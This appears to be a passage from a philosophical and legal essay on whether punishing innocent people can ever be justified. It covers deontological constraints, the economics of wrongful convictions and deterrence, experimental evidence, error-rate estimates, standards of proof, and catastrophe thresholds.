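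Samuel Scheffler gave the best-known statement of the puzzle in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (1985), where he asked, "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?" He traced it to what he called maximizing rationality, the idea that if someone thinks a goal desirable, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, then other things being equal it is rational to choose that option. People reason this way about many things unrelated to consequentialism, so a non-consequentialist can't dismiss the puzzle as one that only consequentialists face.

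In the 1980s, Foot tried to dismiss the puzzle by arguing that talk of better and worse states of affairs belongs to the virtue of benevolence, and that justice limits what benevolence may pursue. On her view, when justice forbids an act, it makes no sense to ask whether the world would be better with it. Scheffler replied that people seem to understand the question, since they often describe a dilemma by saying that violating someone's rights would produce better results. The puzzle also arises without the idea of a better world, as long as the forbidden act would reduce the number of false convictions and false convictions are objectionable.

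A defender of the limit might say that each person has the goal of not framing anyone himself. Scheffler thought an egoist could say this, because an egoist claims to judge conduct only from the agent's standpoint. But when a judge would profit from framing someone, we tell him on moral grounds not to, because framing is objectionable from a standpoint that takes in more than his own interests. From that standpoint, it seems that five framings must be worse than one. Scheffler allowed that such limits might still be defensible, either because they serve some further purpose or because there is more to rationality than maximizing, but he had not found a convincing account of either kind.

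Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), appealed to the fact that people are separate. A patient may accept a painful operation because he himself will benefit later. But when a judge sacrifices one man for five others, no single person both bears the loss and enjoys the gain. Nozick wrote, in a passage that Portmore quotes, that using the man in this way fails to respect the fact that "his is the only life he has".

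This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the benefit to the five makes up for what happens to the one. But the prosecutor's five victims are separate people too, each with only one life. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) contains the general criticism that Nozick's chapter slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". This criticism seems fair here. Separateness gives the one man a complaint that a greater total benefit does not remove, but it doesn't show that his complaint must always prevail.

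Frances Kamm's reply concerns what others may do to people, not what actually happens to them. If the judge may not frame one man even to prevent five framings, everyone has a standing she calls inviolability. The prosecutor's victims keep this standing even though he mistreats them, because he acts wrongly in doing so. If the judge were permitted to frame the one, nobody would have it, including the five he saved. Inviolability comes in degrees. As Portmore explains, a being whom nobody may kill even in self-defence would be more inviolable than one whom people may kill for that reason.

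Kamm's account removes much of the apparent paradox. The prosecutor's crimes do not make anyone less inviolable, so the judge who refuses is not pursuing inviolability inefficiently. Critics can still ask why this status matters most. If people had to do whatever would save the greatest number, everyone would have a different kind of importance, which the five prisoners might prefer. And even if it would be good for people to be inviolable, it does not follow that they are.

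### Chappell's version

Chappell, who defended acting on infallible testimony in the surgeon case, constructed a new puzzle in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021). He grants for the sake of argument that one killing can be worse than five if its purpose is to prevent the five. His cases involve murderers, but they work equally well with judges. Suppose that five corrupt judges are each about to hang an innocent person, and a sixth might stop them by hanging someone else who is innocent. Four things could happen:

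- **Five hangings:** the sixth judge refuses, and the other five go ahead.
- **Successful prevention:** he hangs one person, and this saves the five.
- **Failed prevention:** he hangs one person to save the five, but they die anyway.
- **Six hangings:** he hangs one person for the sheer hell of it, as the others do.

Someone who accepts the limit thinks the sixth judge should refuse. If everyone should want him to do what is right, everyone should prefer five hangings to successful prevention. But successful prevention is surely vastly better than failed prevention, because five more people die when the attempt fails. Chappell uses "vastly" to mean by more than the difference that one additional murder normally makes. Failed prevention is no worse than six hangings, since the same people die and the judge at least meant well. Five hangings must therefore be vastly better than six, even though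 they differ by only one ordinary hanging.

To put numbers on the difficulty, suppose that one additional hanging makes things worse by 1. Six hangings are then worse than five by 1, and successful and failed prevention must both fall between them. So the difference between saving the five and failing to save them must be less than 1, although five lives depend on it. Chappell concludes that someone who accepts the limit cannot take the deaths of the five seriously enough. In the abstract for *Preference and Prevention*, a 2022 talk at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, he says that we must therefore reject such limits.

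Kieran Setiya defends preferring five killings to one killing that would prevent them. He says that once people will die unless someone wrongly kills another person to save them, "the damage has been done". Chappell replies that, on this view, it hardly matters whether the rescue then succeeds.

A defender might object that the ranking mixes two kinds of preference. We want the judge to refuse while he still can, but once he has hanged the man, we can wholeheartedly hope that the five survive. These preferences need not belong in a single ranking. Chappell could reply by asking what someone should hope on hearing the next day that one of the four outcomes has occurred, but not which. Anyone who hopes for successful prevention is hoping that a judge hanged an innocent man.

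One of Chappell's readers took a position close to this. He thought the killing wrong but preferred the outcome in which fewer people died. Chappell replied that this concedes most of the argument, and asked why the judge should care more about the killing being wrong if everyone rightly hopes the judge will do it. *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote* calls such a position "quiet" deontology. Quiet deontologists refuse to do certain things themselves but have no reason to stop others from doing them. If a majority vote decides whether a robot pushes a man in front of a trolley to save more lives, they should abstain and let the consequentialists win.

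Quiet deontology would have a strange implication for courts. Citizens who would never frame anyone would have no reason to pass a law against framing, or to remove a judge who framed someone for a good cause. But a judge acts in the citizens' name and with powers they gave him, so the scapegoat can complain that the citizens, and not only the judge, are using him. This reply does not help with a private killer, because nobody else is responsible for what he does.

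## Whether punishing innocent people deters crime

Someone who believes that the scapegoat has a right not to be framed can condemn the judge without asking whether the hanging would prevent any crime, but a consequentialist has to ask. Carritt assumed that hanging an innocent man as an example could frighten would-be criminals, while Rawls expected that an institution set up to do this would deter people less well than honest courts. Both claims are factual, and economists have studied the closely related question of how mistaken convictions affect people's decisions to commit crimes.

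### Bentham's list and Hart's reply

Bentham considered all punishment an evil, which the law may inflict only to prevent a greater one. *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of his 1789 book on morals and legislation, lists the people it is pointless to punish because a threat could not have influenced them. They are the insane, small children, people who acted by accident, people who acted to escape something worse, and people who could not have known about the law, for example because the legislature passed it after they acted.

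Hart replied that punishing people with genuine excuses might still deter others who hope to invent one. His reply does not depend on far-fetched cases, since, as he pointed out in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, defendants often plead loss of consciousness or mental disorder without any real basis, sometimes successfully. He accepted that a law with excuses might keep order with the least pain, but he thought this was neither obvious nor necessarily true.

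Bentham's own view of punishment makes this reply hard to answer. In a note to the same chapter, he said the most important purpose of punishment is to set an example, because the people tempted to offend far outnumber the one person punished. If so, the effect on that person is a small part of what punishment achieves.

Most of the people on Bentham's list did what the law forbids but had an excuse. The scapegoat did nothing, so his punishment can serve as an example only to people who wrongly believe he is guilty.

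### The standard model

Economists usually assume that a person deciding whether to commit a crime compares the punishment he can expect if he does it with the punishment he can expect if he doesn't. If the sanction is *s*, and the chance of conviction is *g* for a guilty person and *i* for an innocent one, the deterrent is *s* × (*g* − *i*). Anyone who would gain more than this from the crime commits it.

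Suppose the sanction is 100, and the chances of conviction are 0.6 for the guilty and 0.1 for the innocent. The deterrent is the difference in expected punishment, 100 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 50. If courts become more careless and the risk to innocent people rises to 0.2, the deterrent falls to 40. It also falls to 40 if the chance of convicting a guilty person drops to 0.5 instead. Both errors weaken deterrence because they reduce how much punishment a person can expect to avoid by obeying the law. Ivan Png drew attention to this symmetry in 1986.

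This gives consequentialists a reason to avoid false convictions, apart from the suffering of the people convicted. But the model assumes that would-be criminals know their true chances of being convicted. Isaac Ehrlich objected in 1982 that they may mistake convicted innocent people for guilty ones, and so overestimate how many criminals the police catch. In the example, suppose that the risk to innocent people has risen to 0.2, but the public thinks the extra convictions are correct, and so believes that the risk is 0.7 for guilty people and still 0.1 for innocent people. People would then behave as if the deterrent were 60, although it is 40.

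### Mistakes about who did it

The economist Henrik Lando objected to the model even assuming that people know the risks. His paper *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (2006) distinguished mistakes about what happened from mistakes about who did it. A faulty speed camera makes the first kind when it reports a careful driver for speeding. A driver bears this risk only if he obeys the limit, because if he speeds, the report is correct. The police make the second kind when they misread a number plate, and a driver may then be fined for someone else's speeding whether or not he speeds himself.

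If the 0.1 risk in the example comes entirely from mistakes about identity, guilty people bear it too, as part of their 0.6 chance of punishment. When that risk doubles, the chances become 0.7 for the guilty and 0.2 for the innocent, and the deterrent is still 50. The same reasoning applies to murder. A man who decides not to kill his neighbour doesn't have to worry that a court will convict him of killing her, because she will be alive. A court may convict him of some other murder, but killing his neighbour would not remove that danger.

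Lando considered several indirect effects in a working-paper version of the article. Convicting the wrong person may end the search for the real offender. But the conviction may also make the police suspect the same person again later, which gives a would-be offender a further reason to avoid a first conviction. Lando thought most such effects were tiny. With five murders a year for every 100,000 people, an innocent person's yearly risk of being convicted of murder would be only 5 in 100,000 even if courts chose whom to convict at random.

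In *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) replied to Lando that whenever a court convicts the wrong person for a crime, the guilty person goes free. In their example, the fine is 50 dollars and an offender has a 0.5 chance of being convicted, so the deterrent is 25 dollars. Suppose everybody also faces a 0.1 risk of paying for somebody else's crime. That risk cancels out, as Lando had argued, because people face it whether or not they offend. But an offender's chance of being convicted for his own crime also falls, because courts sometimes convict other people in his place. If it falls to 0.4, the deterrent drops to 20 dollars.

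This is right when the police would otherwise have caught the culprit. However, Garoupa and Rizzolli's model matches each wrongful acquittal with a wrongful conviction, which leaves out crimes that nobody would have solved anyway. Lando had estimated that even if there were one wrongful conviction for every ten crimes, and three in ten of the investigations abandoned as a result would have found the culprit, correcting all the wrongful convictions would raise an offender's chance of conviction by only three percentage points (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03). He thought one in ten was far too high for most serious crimes.

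He made an exception for offenders who frame somebody else, since they may commit the crime partly because they expect a false conviction to protect them. When a judge frames an innocent person, the real culprit gets the same protection without having to frame anyone, but can expect it before committing the crime only if judges do this regularly.

Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, again rejected the view that convicting the innocent harms deterrence as much as acquitting the guilty. One reason they gave, according to Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, is that people who obey the law are less likely to face a trial. But Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, had also identified a way that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence, which both sides of the debate had overlooked.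 People fear conviction partly because of the disgrace, and a criminal record carries less disgrace when many of the people who have one are innocent.

Lando concluded that society's strong aversion to convicting innocent people needs some basis other than deterrence. He suggested unfairness, but also a reason that any utilitarian can accept: a sanction harms the person who suffers it, and when that person is innocent there is no gain in deterrence to make up for the harm. So a consequentialist can condemn ordinary false convictions even if they do not increase crime, as long as they do not reduce it.

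### Two experiments on theft

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested the standard model on students at the University of Milan-Bicocca. Each student had to decide whether to steal 10 euros from another student, whose starting amount they did not know. Thieves kept the money but risked a 10-euro fine, and students who stole nothing risked the same fine. The students were told the probability of being fined in each case. At the end, a random draw decided which choices would count, and the students received real money.

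In the first experiment, 48 students made this choice under several error rates. In the four conditions described here, they started with 10 euros. When the imaginary court made no mistakes, a thief always paid back in fines what he had stolen, and 29.2 per cent of the students stole. When the court let half of the thieves off, 81.3 per cent stole. When it caught every thief but also fined half of the students who had not stolen, 86.5 per cent stole. When it made each kind of mistake a quarter of the time, 77.1 per cent stole. The deterrent was 5 euros instead of 10 in all three conditions with errors, so the model correctly predicted a large rise in theft.

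It did not predict that fining the innocent would do more damage than letting off the guilty. The difference in the first experiment was small and only marginally significant. In the second, 144 other students made one choice each, and the difference was larger. When the court fined innocent people, 91.7 per cent stole, compared with 75.0 per cent when it let thieves off.

This might mean that people especially resent punishment for something they did not do, and stop obeying a rule that does not protect them. A simpler explanation is that most people care more about the difference between nothing and 10 euros than between 10 and 20. A student who started with 10 euros and faced a false fine could end up with nothing by being honest, but could guarantee 10 euros by stealing. When the court instead let thieves off, the same student was sure of 10 euros by being honest and might get 20 by stealing.

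To distinguish between these explanations, Rizzolli and Stanca gave some students a different starting amount, so that each kind of error occurred with each range of final amounts. The table shows the percentage of students who stole in the second experiment.

| Court's error | Student ends with 0 or 10 euros | Student ends with 10 or 20 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Fines half of the innocent | 91.7 | 77.8 |
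| Lets off half of the guilty | 94.4 | 75.0 |

The kind of error made almost no difference once the amounts at stake were the same. In a working paper written before the second experiment, Rizzolli and Stanca (2009) attributed the asymmetry mostly to risk aversion and partly to a special aversion to wrongful convictions. In the published version, they attributed all of it to the amounts at stake. But with only 36 students in each cell of the table, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

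These results don't address Lando's objection. Students who stole were never fined for another student's theft, so only honest students could be falsely fined. The experiments show that people steal more when the gap between the risk of being punished if they steal and the risk if they don't shrinks. They don't test whether convicting the wrong person shrinks that gap, which is what Lando questioned.

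### Work instead of fines

A court that convicts more readily will punish more guilty people but also more innocent ones. *Hard labor in the lab* (Rizzolli and Tremewan 2018) compared two imaginary courts. The lenient one punished 50 per cent of thieves and 10 per cent of honest people, and the severe one punished 90 per cent of thieves and 50 per cent of honest people. Stealing raises the chance of punishment by 40 percentage points in both, so on the standard model they should deter theft equally well, at least if people are indifferent to risk.

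The experiment took place in Vienna, and its 146 participants could steal up to 5 euros from somebody else. For 76 of them, the punishment was the tedious task of moving 96 on-screen sliders to the exact middle of their lines. The other 70 faced a fine equal to what each had earlier been willing to pay to avoid that task, which averaged about 1.70 euros. The table gives the percentage who stole.

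| Punishment | No court | Lenient court | Severe court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 65.7 | 57.1 | 55.7 |
| Slider task | 75.0 | 63.2 | 48.7 |

The severe court deterred noticeably more people than the lenient one when the punishment was the slider task, but the two had about the same effect when it was a fine. Rizzolli and Tremewan suggest that a severe court expresses stronger condemnation of theft, because it shows that the authorities will sacrifice innocent people to catch the guilty. They inferred this mainly because other explanations, such as attitudes to risk, failed, and they call for further work.

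A consequentialist should take this result seriously, because it suggests that a willingness to punish innocent people might sometimes deter crime even when everybody knows about it. But it does not show that punishing the innocent deters anyone by itself, since the severe court also punished many more thieves. It also does not make the severe court look attractive. For every 100 people, there were about 14 fewer thefts than under the lenient court, but on the stated probabilities the severe court would make about 26 honest people do the sliders instead of 4. Those who did steal also took more under the severe court, so the average amount stolen per person fell only from 3.01 to 2.43 euros.

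Other laboratory studies summarised by Rizzolli and Tremewan also had mixed results. Grechenig and colleagues found in 2010 that judicial errors greatly weakened deterrence in a game where people could contribute to a common fund. Marchegiani and colleagues found in 2016 that wrongful punishment did more harm than wrongful leniency in a game between employers and workers. In the same year, Markussen and colleagues found that the two errors did equal harm, but that wrongful punishment did less harm when participants had voted on which kind of error to face.

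### Evidence from actual courts

False convictions are much harder to study outside the laboratory, because official figures do not separate them from correct ones. If convictions rise, there may be more crime, or the courts may be convicting more of the guilty or more of the innocent. Sarel cites his own 2018 study as empirical evidence that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence.

In his 2020 paper, he questions the standard model's assumption that innocent and guilty defendants receive the same sentence. He found that American defendants who were later exonerated had received lower sentences than other convicted defendants. He suggests that judges who are unsure of someone's guilt sometimes convict but reduce the punishment. If so, false convictions weaken deterrence less than the standard model implies. Suppose innocent people in the earlier example receive a sanction of 60 instead of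 100. Raising their risk of punishment from 0.1 to 0.2 then lowers the deterrent from 54 to 48, a loss of 6 instead of 10.

Exonerated people may not be typical of innocent people in prison, so this evidence is indirect. It is also least likely to apply to a scapegoat, because a judge who frames a man to satisfy a mob will not give him a lighter sentence when the evidence is thin. Sarel notes that framed defendants can look very guilty and so receive harsher sentences, and he found longer sentences among exonerated people when the misleading evidence was stronger.

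### Convicting one man in secret

The experimenters told participants in the theft experiments their exact risk of false punishment. Nobody knows that risk for a real court. According to Sarel, estimates of the proportion of convictions that are false range from 0.016 to 15 per cent. A judge who frames someone also needs to hide from the public that the conviction is false. If he does, people have no new reason to think that innocence offers less protection than before, so the effect that Rizzolli and Stanca measured does not occur.

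The experiments also did not test deterrence by example, which is how Carritt's hanging is supposed to work, because no participant saw anyone else's punishment before deciding whether to steal. The false punishments also happened by chance, whereas Carritt's officials choose a particular man and lie about him. To test his case, an experimenter would have to show participants a punishment, mislead them about whether the person deserved it, and see whether they then stole less. Ehrlich's argument suggests that some of them would steal less.

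The laboratory results are more relevant to telishment, because the public would know about that institution. Lando's distinction still weakens the part of Rawls's argument that compares telishment to a shop where people learn the price only after agreeing to buy. If officials telish people for crimes that others committed, someone may be telished whether or not he commits a crime, and a risk that everybody faces equally gives nobody a reason to commit more crimes. Rawls's points about fear and distrust of the courts do not depend on this comparison.

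A single false conviction can deter many people only where the police have been failing badly. Carritt's argument therefore depends on a case like the one he imagined, a wave of very cruel crimes for which the police had caught nobody. Suppose there have been 20 such crimes, the sanction is 100, and people ignore the risk to the innocent. One hanging then raises the apparent chance of punishment from zero to 1 in 20, and the apparent deterrent, which is that chance multiplied by the sanction, from 0 to 5. If the police had instead solved 600 of 1,000 crimes, one more conviction would raise the deterrent only from 60 to 60.1.

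Even then, it will not deceive everybody. Whoever committed the crime knows that the court has convicted the wrong person, and may also realise that the police have stopped looking for the real culprit. If one gang committed all 20 crimes, hanging an innocent man may frighten people who were only thinking about such a crime, but it will reassure the gang.

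## Wrongful convictions, risk and catastrophe: how strict the limit can be

Even a court that never frames anyone will convict some innocent people by mistake, and the people who design courts know this. A ban on punishing the innocent can't forbid every such mistake unless it also forbids criminal courts, so anyone who accepts a ban has to say how much risk of error it allows. They also have to say whether a great enough disaster could override it.

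### How often courts get it wrong

Sarel's range for the share of convictions that are false, 0.016 to 15 per cent, is wide because nobody rechecks most verdicts. In 2006 Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court put the American error rate at 0.027 per cent. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, call this claim silly. Scalia had divided the known exonerations, almost all of them for murder or rape, by the number of convictions for every kind of felony, including car theft and tax evasion. He therefore counted every undiscovered mistake as a correct verdict. About 95 per cent of American felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and few of those cases are ever re-examined.

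Death sentences are the exception, because lawyers and judges go on examining the case for as long as the prisoner faces execution. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004. The authorities exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6 per cent, in proceedings that began before the end of 2004. That figure understates the number of mistakes, because some of the prisoners had arrived on death row only a year or two earlier, and many others had left it for a life sentence, after which the search for errors mostly stops. Gross and colleagues found that prisoners no longer under threat of execution were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those still under threat.

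They therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a trial early, to estimate what share of prisoners the authorities would exonerate if all of them stayed under threat of execution. The estimate was 4.1 per cent after 21.4 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.8 to 5.2 per cent.

The method assumes that prisoners who leave death row are as likely to be innocent as those who stay, which is doubtful. Courts probably take more care with people they are about to execute, and they are more willing to reduce a sentence when they have doubts about guilt. To allow for this, Gross and colleagues assumed that nobody who was executed would have been exonerated, and that prisoners with reduced sentences were twice as likely as average to be exonerated. The estimate then rose to 4.4 per cent. If one in ten of the exonerated prisoners was guilty,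 it would fall to 3.7 per cent. The estimate does not apply to other crimes, since prosecutors may pursue cases on weaker evidence when somebody has died.

Counts of exonerations are more up to date but are a weaker guide to how often courts err. Toglia, Helm and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, report 3,797 exonerations in the United States since 1989, and 507 in the United Kingdom and 144 in twenty other European countries since 1970. They warn against reading these numbers as rates, because the registries define exoneration differently and researchers can't see the court files in much of Europe.

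The National Registry of Exonerations counted 97 American exonerations in 2025, the latest year available. Levy (2026) quotes its report in *April 14*, a post on a blog about forensic errors. The total is the lowest in any of the Registry's annual reports since the one for 2013, but it will rise as the Registry hears of more cases. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted 147 for 2024, and the Registry has since added eleven. A low total is also weak evidence about recent trials, because exoneration can come decades after conviction. Subramanyam Vedam, exonerated in 2025, had spent more than forty years in prison for a murder.

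Some of these people were deliberately framed. The Registry's highest totals come from groups of drug cases, including 99 exonerations in 2022 in Cook County, Illinois, where a Chicago police sergeant and his officers had planted drugs and weapons on people. Nearly everyone in this debate would condemn those officers, but it is harder to say what a ban on punishing the innocent implies for an honest court.

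### Knowing that someone is innocent

Foot's judge knows that the man in front of him is innocent, while a legislature that sets up criminal courts knows only that they will convict some innocent people. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that this difference may not be enough to defend Anscombe's absolute ban. If it is always wrong to punish an innocent person knowingly, it also seems wrong to set up a system that one knows will punish some innocent people.

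Anscombe's defenders can answer that the judge needs the innocent man to hang, whereas the legislature would prefer that its courts never made a mistake. Under the doctrine of double effect, it is always wrong to aim at harming an innocent person, but sometimes permissible to cause such harm as a foreseen side effect. But any judge who sends someone to prison aims to harm that person, and there is some chance that the person is innocent. Huemer points out that the doctrine doesn't specify how large that chance may be.

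If the ban covers only punishing people whom the punisher knows to be innocent, it is far too weak to stand alone, because a court that decided cases by tossing a coin would never break it. Anyone who reads the ban this way needs a second principle about how careful courts must be.

Alan Wertheimer argued in 1977 that this second principle should be utilitarian. He noted that philosophers usually treat deliberate punishment of the innocent as a special problem for utilitarians, but that mistaken punishment is a problem for anyone who thinks the guilty should be punished. He thought utilitarian considerations were better suited than considerations of justice to deciding how many mistakes a society should accept.

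Saul Smilansky instead used mistaken punishment as an argument against utilitarians. In his 1990 article *Utilitarianism and the Punishment of the Innocent*, he argued that utilitarians should favour a lower standard of proof. This version of the objection is harder to dismiss as fanciful than the scapegoat case, because every legal system has to choose a standard of proof, even where there is no mob to appease or secret to keep.

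### Ten innocent people or fifty

Suppose 10,000 people stand trial, 9,000 of them guilty and 1,000 innocent. The court can use a strict standard of proof or a looser one.

| | Strict standard | Looser standard |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people convicted | 7,200 | 8,100 |
| Innocent people convicted | 10 | 50 |
| Share of convictions that are false | 0.14% | 0.61% |

Suppose also that the looser standard would prevent 300 serious crimes, or 7.5 for each of the 40 additional innocent people it sends to prison. If being the victim of such a crime is about as bad as being wrongly imprisoned, a utilitarian who counts only these two groups has to choose the looser standard. Smilansky had this kind of result in mind.

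But a utilitarian should also count the other 900 people who go to prison, because he regards the suffering of the guilty as bad too. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2011), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, base their case for strict standards on this point. The title comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Economists had often explained such views by assuming that a false conviction is morally worse than a false acquittal, and Rizzolli and Saraceno wanted to do without that assumption.

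The argument starts from the standard model, in which courts deter most when the gap between a guilty person's chance of conviction and an innocent person's is widest. In the example, that gap is 80 − 1 = 79 percentage points under the strict standard and 90 − 5 = 85 under the looser one. If a court already using the standard with the widest possible gap becomes very slightly stricter, it loses almost no deterrence, because the gap barely changes near its widest point. But it punishes fewer people, and every punishment harms the person punished and costs the public money. So the best standard is always somewhat stricter than the one that deters most.

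How much stricter the standard should be depends on how the harm of a punishment compares with the harm of a crime. In the example, the looser standard adds 940 punishments and prevents 300 crimes, so it is worth adopting only if a crime does more than about 3.1 times (940 ÷ 300) as much harm as a punishment. If the average sentence is five years, the looser standard adds 4,700 years in prison, nearly sixteen for each crime prevented. That may be justified if the crimes are murders, but hardly if they are burglaries.

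This is a real answer to Smilansky, although the model assumes that both kinds of error weaken deterrence equally, which Lando disputes. But it is an odd way to protect the innocent, because 900 of the 940 people whom the strict standard keeps out of prison are guilty, and on this argument sparing a guilty person is worth just as much as sparing an innocent one. The argument also implies that the standard should be lower where punishment costs little, as Rizzolli and Saraceno say of administrative penalties. And if two crimes carry the same sentence, courts should demand less evidence for the more harmful one. An innocent defendant could object to getting less protection because he was accused of a worse crime. Rizzolli and Saraceno share the ethical objection to convicting the innocent, and note that adding it to the model makes the best standard stricter still.

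A rule consequentialist has little to add here, since a standard of proof is already a public rule that applies to every case. He would count the fear that innocent people feel when their chance of being convicted, if tried, rises from one in 100 to one in 20, but he would also have to count the fear of crime. An agent-relative consequentialist might count each false conviction as several times worse, relative to the state, than a crime by somebody else. At any weight above 7.5, the 40 extra false convictions outweigh the 300 crimes. But those weights were meant to express the special wrong of framing a person, and it isn't clear that an honest mistake should get the same weight.

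Critics of consequentialism don't have an easy answer either. If their ban covers mistakes that the state can foresee, it forbids both standards, because even the strict one convicts ten innocent people. If it covers only people known to be innocent, it permits both, and preventing 300 crimes looks like a good reason to choose the looser one. They can instead say that each person has a right not to run too high a risk of false conviction, and that one in 20 is too high, but they would then have to decide whether it is still too high if the looser standard prevented 30,000 crimes. The strict standard also lets 900 more guilty people go free to spare 40 innocent ones, which is 22.5 for each. If Blackstone's ratio means that at most ten guilty people should go free for each innocent person spared, it favors the looser standard.

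### Two convictions at 4 per cent

A critic who believes in an absolute ban might set a maximum risk instead of weighing risks against crimes. In 2006, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that this leads to a paradox, using an example that Tarsney describes in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. They may be trying to kill, or they may not know of the danger. You believe that you ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save his victims, but that killing an innocent person is absolutely wrong. How sure must you be that a skier is guilty before you shoot?

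A judge who accepts an absolute ban on punishing the innocent seems to need a threshold, somewhere between any chance of innocence and certainty of it, at which the ban applies. If any chance of innocence rules out conviction, he can never convict. If only certainty does, the ban will almost never apply, perhaps not even to Foot's judge, who can't quite exclude the possibility that his scapegoat is guilty.

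Suppose a judge may not convict anyone whose chance of innocence is above 5 per cent. Two defendants in unrelated cases each have a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, so he may convict each of them, whatever he does with the other. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − (0.96 × 0.96), or 7.8 per cent. If he applies the limit to the two convictions together, he may not convict both.

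Better evidence only postpones the problem. If each defendant had just a 0.1 per cent chance of being innocent, the judge would exceed the 5 per cent limit at his 52nd conviction. Huemer shows that consequentialists can run into the same difficulty. It arises for anyone who thinks one consideration outweighs any amount of another, such as a consequentialist who treats a false conviction as infinitely bad.

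Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that a threshold makes sense if the ban rests on what each individual can object to. Each defendant can complain that the judge is running a 4 per cent risk of punishing him unjustly. Neither can complain about the 7.8 per cent risk that at least one of them will be punished unjustly, because neither individually faces that risk. This reply fits criminal trials well, since each defendant is entitled to a verdict on the evidence against him.

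Tarsney replies that absolute bans apply to each choice separately, so a pair of convictions has no moral status beyond that of its parts. He admits that this has a strange consequence. If your only options were to shoot both skiers with one bullet or to shoot neither, shooting would be a single choice with too high a risk. You would have to let twenty people die, even though you would have been allowed to shoot the skiers one at a time. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch can avoid this consequence, because each skier's complaint is the same however many bullets you use.

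Neither reply explains why the threshold should be 5 per cent and not 3 or 10. Tarsney offers an argument for a particular number. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but would rather go to a match. You think keeping a promise is better than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any loss of fun. If the chance that you promised is at least one half, painting is at least as likely as the match to reach any given level of value, so you have no reason to choose the match. Below one half, the match is more likely to turn out at least as well as going to the match having made no promise, so the argument no longer applies.

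A threshold of one half is alarmingly low for courts. Tarsney agrees that a judge should still worry about punishing an innocent person when the chance of doing so is 0.49 rather than 0.51. He presents his argument as setting a minimum, to which supporters of the ban may add stricter requirements on other grounds.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the idea that a small risk of doing wrong is a small portion of that wrong. He thinks that moral rules apply to what people intentionally do, and that a change in the risk can change which act that is. In his example, a driver may not take a truck across farmland where children often run about unseen, but may do so to deliver food in a famine when the children are strictly kept away for the harvest. On this view, convicting somebody on compelling evidence after a fair trial is a different act from convicting him on a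 hunch, not just a safer version of it. That matches how people talk about trials and explains why convicting on a hunch is wrong even if the defendant turns out to be guilty, but somebody still has to decide when evidence is compelling.

### When disaster threatens

A critic can avoid Jackson and Smith's paradox by no longer treating the constraint as absolute. If punishing an innocent person is very bad but not infinitely bad, a 4 per cent chance of doing so counts for 4 per cent as much, and two such chances count for twice that. A large enough benefit can then outweigh even the certainty of punishing an innocent person. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what was distinctive about theories with such a constraint. Many of their defenders have wanted an exception for catastrophes anyway.

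Nozick left open whether his side constraints had a threshold beyond which the consequences decide. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher and leading retributivist, held that the ban on punishing the innocent does have one, but that below it the ban holds even when breaking it would do more good. On his view, Foot's judge must let the five hostages die, but a government might execute an innocent man to prevent a nuclear war.

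Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objected that any such threshold is arbitrary. Suppose it is 1,000 lives. The judge must then refuse to frame anyone while a mob holds 999 hostages, but may do it once the mob seizes one more. The thousandth life is worth no more than the others, so it is hard to see how it could make such a difference.

Moore's defenders can say that the threshold is vague, like the boundary between a hill and a mountain, and that 1,000 is only an illustration. This deals with the exact number but not with the sudden change at the threshold. A better answer is that the hostages' lives count even below the threshold, but are outweighed by a very strong reason not to frame anyone. Near the threshold the reasons on each side are almost equal, so one more life can decide the matter without being worth more than any other. But the judge is then weighing the innocent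 man's claim against other people's lives however many hostages there are, and it becomes harder to say how Moore's theory differs from an agent-relative consequentialism like Portmore's.

Act consequentialists think any net gain is enough to make an act right, but they still need a threshold for the rule that officials should follow, and they can calculate it. In the earlier example with 100,000 tense cases, officials who decided to frame somebody were right about one time in 54, and each mistake took 2 lives. At that error rate, allowing exceptions saves lives overall only if a justified exception saves more than 53 × 2 = 106 lives. Hooker's disaster exception has a similar basis, though he doesn't say exactly how large the disaster must be, which is reasonable in a rule that ordinary people have to learn.

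So consequentialists can explain where the exception begins, but their explanation makes the scapegoat's protection depend on how often officials are wrong. If officials were right one time in five, the threshold would fall from 106 lives to 8. Critics will say that a man's claim not to hang for somebody else's crime doesn't weaken as judges get better at predicting riots. For them, the threshold reflects how seriously he is wronged, and even when disaster overrides his claim, there is a loss that, as Hart thought, the lives saved do not replace. But they can work out the number only by asking what they would accept in one case after another.

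A high threshold also causes trouble in ordinary trials if the wrong of punishing someone who may be innocent is proportional to the chance that they are. Suppose that only saving 1,000 lives could justify executing a man known to be innocent. Executing someone with a 4.1 per cent chance of being innocent, the rate that Gross and colleagues estimated for American death sentences, would then have to save 41 lives. Opponents of the death penalty may welcome that result, but the same arithmetic applies to prison. Suppose that only preventing 1,000 serious crimes could justify knowingly jailing an innocent person. About one in 23 of the 940 extra convictions under the looser standard is false, so each would have to prevent more than 40 crimes, but all 940 together prevent only 300.

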